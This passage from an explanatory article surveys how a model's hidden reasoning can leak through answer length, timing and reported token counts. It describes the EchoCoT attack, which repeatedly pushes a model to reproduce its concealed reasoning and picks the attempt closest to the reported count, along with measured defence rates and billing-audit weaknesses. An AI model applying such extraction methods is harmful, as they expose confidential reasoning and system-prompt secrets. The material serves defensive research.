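Waiting is unnecessary if the model never starts reasoning that depends on a secret. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green suggests models may need "policy gates", checks that decide whether a request is acceptable before the model reasons about it. But he notes that applying a policy often takes reasoning.

That objection is strongest if the check can read the secret, because an attacker could then try to make the check take longer for one value than for another. But a separate model could check the user's message without seeing the system prompt's confidential contents, so its reasoning time couldn't depend on them. It might still recognise Green's request, which openly asks for different amounts of work depending on a hidden bit.

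More natural requests would be harder to judge. A customer might write, "If my order qualifies for a refund, work out the amount." This also asks for more work in one case than in another, and which case applies may depend on records the customer can't see. A strict check would refuse many such requests, while a lenient one would let an attacker disguise a question about a secret as ordinary business. Green didn't build or test a check, so how often one would make mistakes is unknown.

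A check also can't protect users from an eavesdropper. The service has no reason to refuse a patient who asks a medical chatbot about a diagnosis, but the length of the answer may still reveal something to the eavesdropper.

### Hiding the reported token count

The reasoning-token count that API customers receive can help an attacker recover the reasoning. EchoCoT, an attack by Qu and colleagues, repeatedly pushes a model to reproduce its hidden reasoning. The attacker can then keep the attempt whose length is closest to the reported count.

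The researchers tested defences on DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models whose real reasoning they could read. They counted an attempt as successful if its length was within 10% of the original and at least 90% of the tokens matched. These are the averages over 100 questions per model:

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Reasoning count removed | 14.7% |
| Reasoning count removed, attacker adapts | 30.3% |
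| All token counts removed | 12.0–15.0% |
| Reasoning count wrong by up to 10% | 17.0% |
| Reasoning count wrong by 20–30% | 13.0% |
| System prompt forbids revealing the reasoning, attacker adapts | 9.7% |

Removing only the reasoning count does not fully hide it. The service in this test still reported the total, so the attacker could estimate the tokens in the prompt and visible answer and subtract them to get roughly the reasoning count. When the researchers removed all the counts, no method they found for choosing among the attempts succeeded more than 15% of the time.

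Adding small random errors to the count worked almost as well, but the attacker in that test treated the false count as exact. An attacker who knew about the errors might do better. The result also suggests that a rough estimate from response time would be a poor substitute for the exact count.

The defensive system prompt had the lowest average, but the attack still succeeded 29% of the time on DeepSeek. Deleting the reasoning before the attacker could ask for it cut the attack's success rate to zero on all three models. Qu and colleagues consider this impractical because models need their earlier reasoning to continue multi-step tasks.

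### Checking the bill

Hiding or blurring the token count makes it harder for customers to check their bills. *CoIn* (2025) reports that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls for independent audits of these hidden tokens. If a provider blurs the count and bills a customer for 1,250 tokens when the model used 1,000, the customer can't tell whether the extra 250 are a privacy measure or an overcharge.

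A provider can still overcharge while reporting a token count that looks exact. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest provider to test three auditing methods. Against the method from *CoIn*, they could inflate the count by an average of 1,469% without detection, enough to turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. They also inflated PALACE's predictions by tampering with its training data. The third method lets the auditor read all the reasoning, but they still overcharged by 50.85%, offsetting large over-reports on a few requests with tiny under-reports on the rest.

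Reported counts therefore help customers track their spending more than they protect against fraud. Hoque and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could count the tokens and sign a receipt. But a provider could feed the hardware invented reasoning, so it would also have to prove that the model generated those tokens. The researchers didn't build such a system, and they describe its cost at scale as an open question.

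A bill can also reveal what a timing defence hides. In their cache system, Sun and Xiao make the usage record and price match the disguised timing, so a customer whose prompt was in the cache pays as if it wasn't. The same rule would be harder to justify for reasoning. If a service rounded 1,100 reasoning tokens up to 2,000, it would have to either reveal the true length on the bill or charge for 900 tokens that the model never generated.

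A flat price per request would avoid both problems, but customers with easy requests would subsidise those with hard ones. Reporting only a daily total would hide the individual counts from anyone who sees the bill later, but an attacker with their own account could send a single request in a day and read its count from the total.

This conflict arises only when the paying customer is the attacker, as in EchoCoT. A developer worried about their own application's users can use the exact counts to check the bill without showing them to those users, although the users can still time the answers.
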